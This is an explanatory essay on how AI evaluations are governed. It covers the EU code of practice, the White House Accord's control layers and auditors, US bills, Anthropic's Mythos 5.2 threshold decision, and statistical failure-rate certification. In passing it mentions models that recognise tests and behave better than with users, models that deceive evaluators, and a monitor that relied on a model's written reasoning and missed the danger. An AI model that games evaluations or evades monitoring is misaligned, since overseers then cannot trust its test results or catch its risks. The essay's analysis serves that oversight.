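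The letter asks NIST to treat discriminatory outputs as a worst-case behaviour that evaluators must assess in fields such as housing and lending. That description fits a single shocking answer, but much discrimination appears only as a difference between averages. If a model recommends a good school district to 30 per cent of white buyers and 25 per cent of otherwise identical Black buyers, no single answer looks wrong, and a tester needs about 1,250 simulated buyers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. The letter also asks for results broken down by protected group, which would detect such gaps better. AI 800-2 is voluntary, so NIST couldn't use it to require either practice.

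*The Benchmark Trap* (August 2026) also examines who chooses the measures. It argues that a few wealthy institutions create the most influential benchmarks, that these benchmarks over-represent Western and male subjects, and that other researchers must compete on them to get noticed. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for and then used to promote its o3 model. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which built the test, disclosed the funding until o3's release. They had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the questions.

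Anyone can publish a benchmark, but the paper argues that few people can get one adopted, and that researchers who reject the popular tests may find their work ignored. This describes the incentives fairly, but it doesn't show that any particular benchmark gives wrong results, since a narrow test from a rich company can still be accurate about what it covers.

The new guidance addresses part of the criticism. ISED's rule on conflicts of interest would have required Epoch AI to disclose OpenAI's funding, and AITE lets outsiders propose what NIST should test. But in the early phases NIST will choose among data providers based on how easy their tests are to add and how much impact it expects them to have, so the agency still decides what to test. The Network leaves that decision to evaluators and their clients. In its example, a firm that uses AI to screen job applicants may prefer a system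 that misses few strong candidates or one that lets few weak ones through, depending on the firm's objectives. The applicants have no say in that choice, though either kind of mistake harms them.

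## Evaluations in law and in company commitments

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risk. This duty can apply before a developer runs any test, because the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. When Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) studied the duty, no other jurisdiction had one, and no standards existed for the quality of the evaluations. They proposed several criteria, including internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

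### The EU's code of practice

All three criteria are now in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote the chapter in working groups whose chairs included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its Appendix 3 covers evaluations and sets four main requirements for the tests themselves. The examples in the last column don't come from the code.

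| Demand | Meaning | A test that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is correct for the test that the developer ran | The model had seen the answers in training |
| External validity | The result holds outside the test | The model recognised the test and behaved better than it would with users |
| Reproducibility | Someone who repeats the test gets a consistent result | The developer didn't record the prompts or the scaffold |
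| Elicitation | Testers use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out the model's abilities | Testers stopped at one million tokens when an attacker could afford ten million |

The elicitation rule is the most specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation methods must match what likely attackers could do and how people will use the model, for example by adding computation, tools or further training. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included flexible token limits for cybersecurity tasks. On some tests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons, Anthropic reported whether the model succeeded at least once in five tries.

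This rule comes close to requiring a worst-case claim, because it specifies whose effort testers must match. The developer still has to decide who the likely attackers are, and a regulator worried about foreign governments might reject a choice like OpenAI's for gpt-oss.

Appendix 3 sets no sample size, confidence level or passing score. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more detail about benchmarks and uplift studies, but nobody has to follow it. A phrase like "state of the art" lets the duty become stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the code. But a developer can't be sure beforehand whether a test will satisfy the regulator, so the code falls short of what Apollo Research called "ready for law".

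The code has stricter rules on external testing than the Act, whose recitals allow developers to use internal or external testers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires qualified independent evaluators to assess the model unless it has already proved comparably safe, or the developer has made reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and failed. The evaluators should get access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Many external evaluators have had much less access.

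Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not, but the Act's duty to evaluate still applies to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might influence expectations around the world.

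The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model, order a recall, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Until the Commission or a court rules on a disputed evaluation, developers have to judge for themselves whether their methods are good enough.

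### The White House Accord

US federal law contains no such duty. The closest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now represented by SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company promised:

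1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

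The promises had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the new deadlines:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A safety team of its own, a contract with an outside auditor, and a published timetable for technical controls |
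| End of January 2027 | Minimum in-house standards for the controls and, as an aim, a first compliance review by independent board members |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit. The wording about the board is also weak, since the White House says only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting by that date (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post).

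The companies largely decide what the auditors will test against. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the Accord's instruction to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Each company decides what these are intended to do and writes the minimum internal standards. The standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor, so an auditor who starts work in December may have little more than a plan to check against.

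A control can also operate as intended and still miss the danger, as Anthropic's monitoring system did when it relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning. An auditor who checked only that the system read the reasoning and raised alarms as designed could have approved it. Replaying a known incident, as Anthropic did, is a much better test. The Accord allows auditors to run such replays but doesn't call for them.

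Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that the December announcement does not define the "critical areas" for monitoring. The September text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but it gives no level of risk at which a company would have to act. More detail may come later, because the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted in the Accord that lawmakers may eventually turn the measures into law. Faisal adds that the companies will now communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum.

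The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, urged him to publish the framework. Outsiders can't tell how much a favourable review means without knowing what the reviewers look for.

### Rules for the auditors

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review. Another might agree on a scope that leaves out a major risk, and customers could mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications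 for auditors, disclosure of their commercial ties, and independent checks on their work.

She runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance, and would probably gain business if the rules favoured accredited auditors. But her description of the gap fits the Accord's wording, which specifies only an "independent external auditor or evaluator". Her remedy needs more caution because, as she acknowledges, assurance professionals know how to check controls and evidence, technical evaluators understand how models behave, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. An auditor with excellent accreditation in checking controls may not know how to elicit a dangerous ability from a model.

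Two weeks before the Accord, the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). It warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important causes of harm, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Under the Accord, the companies have a great deal of control over the scope of their own audits, so these could also be too narrow to change the companies' behaviour much.

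CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) does list advantages of outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. But CDT also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. The measurement failure is a deeper problem than the one Avani Desai describes. If a company's bias test mostly measures reasoning, as BBQ accuracy seems to, even a fully independent auditor who runs it will get the same misleading score.

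### Bills before the US Congress

Congress is considering rules that would give evaluations more legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (the newsletter Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December.

| Proposal | What it would mean for evaluations |
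|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and most of the measures would take 18 months to start |

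The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, also has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

Whether a developer needs approval to release a model or a regulator has to justify blocking it matters most when a test is inconclusive. METR got such a result in June, when it used its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. If the developer has to persuade the regulator that the model is safe enough, an inconclusive test may keep it off the market, but if the regulator has to show that the model is dangerous, the release may go ahead. Drug companies need approval, which gives them a strong reason to pay for better trials. But if AI developers needed it too, a regulator with poor tests could delay harmless models for months without learning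 much.

Evaluators placed inside a company could see the records of failed tests and the settings that testers tried and dropped. They could also run tests during training instead of waiting for a finished model. They would still need a definition of a dangerous result. An evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for years may also become less willing to criticise them.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

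Companies already make release decisions by comparing evaluation results with their own thresholds. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

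This is a claim about the upper limit of a capability, so its strength depends on how hard the testers searched. Developers can't get direct evidence, because nobody can responsibly run a trial in which people try to create a new weapon. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues is of little help, because it tested novices on known laboratory steps. A novel weapon would probably require trained scientists, who would use a model very differently. A developer therefore has to combine indirect evidence, such as scores on parts of the work and experts' opinions of the model's ideas, and judge what it shows overall.

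In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. His agreement offers some support, though less than an independent team repeating the tests would. However, he questioned whether tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Suppose a company sets its threshold for stronger safeguards at 60 points on a biology test, and its last three models scored 20, 28 and 36. The company might expect the next model to score about 44 and plan to have the safeguards ready two models after that. If the next model scores 70, the test has worked, because it reveals the jump before release. But the safeguards don't exist yet, and the company's own staff may already be using the model. The company then has to hold the model back, possibly while competitors release theirs, or find a reason to doubt the result.

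Tests can miss a jump in ability if they don't cover the ability that improved. A model might become much better at planning experiments while its score on questions about published biology stays near the maximum. Testing more often during training would help with the first problem but not with this one. The company would need new tasks, and would have to choose them before knowing which ability was about to improve.

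### A proposal to certify failure rates

Neither the EU's code nor the Accord says how often an AI system may fail. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to decide this in advance and then certify systems by statistical testing. Their procedure, simplified, works as follows:

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of input variations that the certificate will cover, ε.
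2. The tester draws a random sample of inputs and keeps the ones that the system classifies correctly.
3. For each of these inputs, a program makes many slightly altered copies and records the system's confidence in its most likely wrong answer.
4. If those confidence values follow a bell curve, or can be converted to follow one, the program uses the curve to estimate the chance that an alteration will cause a mistake.
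5. The program averages the chances over all the inputs and adds a margin for sampling error, which it calculates with Hoeffding's inequality.
6. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with a car's emergency braking system. The alterations simulate glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. Each condition gets a share of the permitted risk, weighted by how often drivers encounter it. They present the case as a proof of concept and have not yet certified a real system.

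The proposal has several advantages. The tester doesn't need access to the system's internal workings, and anyone can repeat the test against the same published limits. A developer that updates the system has to test it again. Fixing δ beforehand would also prevent disputes like the one over gpt-oss, in which METR asked for clear thresholds and OpenAI didn't disclose them.

### What the safety margin costs

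Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. It applies to any quantity between 0 and 1. If a tester runs *n* independent trials, marks each as a pass or a failure and sees no failures, the inequality gives this upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence:

√(ln 20 / 2*n*)

To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the tester needs ln 20 / (2 × 0.0001²) trials, or about 150 million. With the exact calculation for trials without a failure, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the tester needs only about 30,000.

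| Highest failure rate to certify | Trials by the exact method | Trials by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 150 million |

Each row is ten times as strict as the one above, which multiplies the exact number by about ten and Hoeffding's by a hundred. Hoeffding's number is so large because the inequality allows for the most variable case, in which about half of the trials fail. Results vary far less when failures are very rare, but the formula doesn't account for this.

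For the braking system, Levy and Perl suggest a limit of one failure per billion hours at 99 per cent confidence. If each trial counted as one hour, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 billion billion trials, which would take 73,000 years on a computer that ran a million trials a second. The exact method would require 4.6 billion trials, which would take the same computer 77 minutes. Both counts may be too low, because a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, and the permitted failure rate per picture might have to be much lower than the rate per hour.

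A regulator could solve this part of the problem by using the exact method and counting actual mistakes. The procedure Levy and Perl describe would still have other faults. It keeps only inputs that the system already classifies correctly, so it measures whether a correct answer stays correct when the input changes slightly. If a braking system failed to see 5 per cent of pedestrians in clear pictures, the procedure would drop those pictures from the sample, and the certificate wouldn't reflect the failures.

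The margin in step 5 also doesn't cover errors in the bell curves from step 4. Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which the method's estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values, but the comparison used networks of about 300 artificial neurons, small enough for a program to calculate the exact answer. When the method was applied to language models and random typing errors, the confidence values often didn't follow a bell curve. In one case the method estimated that 94.44 per cent of altered inputs were safe, when the true figure was 94.61. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of about 5 per cent, but it is 17 times as large as a limit of 1 in 10,000.

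### Who would choose the limit and the inputs

Levy and Perl argue that δ is a value judgement that engineers can't make for everyone else. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for faster travel. They leave open how the authority should reach its decision, but want it to publish the figure and its reasons so that the people affected can challenge them.

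The range of inputs is harder to agree on, because the regulator and the developer would choose it together. The developer usually knows far more about how people use its product. It also benefits from a narrow range, since a system is easier to certify for clear weather than for snow. When the confidence values don't follow a bell curve, Levy and Perl recommend narrowing the range until they do. They require the certificate to mark which inputs fall outside the range, but a buyer may see only that the product has passed. They acknowledge that a badly chosen range could produce a certificate that says little about safety in practice.

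For a braking system, a regulator could check the range of conditions a certificate covers against records of weather, roads and crashes. A general-purpose chatbot has no settled conditions of use. If the regulator chose last year's conversations as the test distribution, the certificate would support an average-case claim about users like last year's. A new feature might change what people ask within weeks. A certificate for a narrower product, such as a chatbot that only answers billing questions, would be easier to define and keep up to date.

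The method also excludes deliberate attacks, because it treats failures as random events. A certified failure rate could help a bank decide whether to let a model answer its customers, but it couldn't have shown whether Claude Mythos 5.2 was below Anthropic's higher threshold, because that depends on what a determined person could get the model to do.
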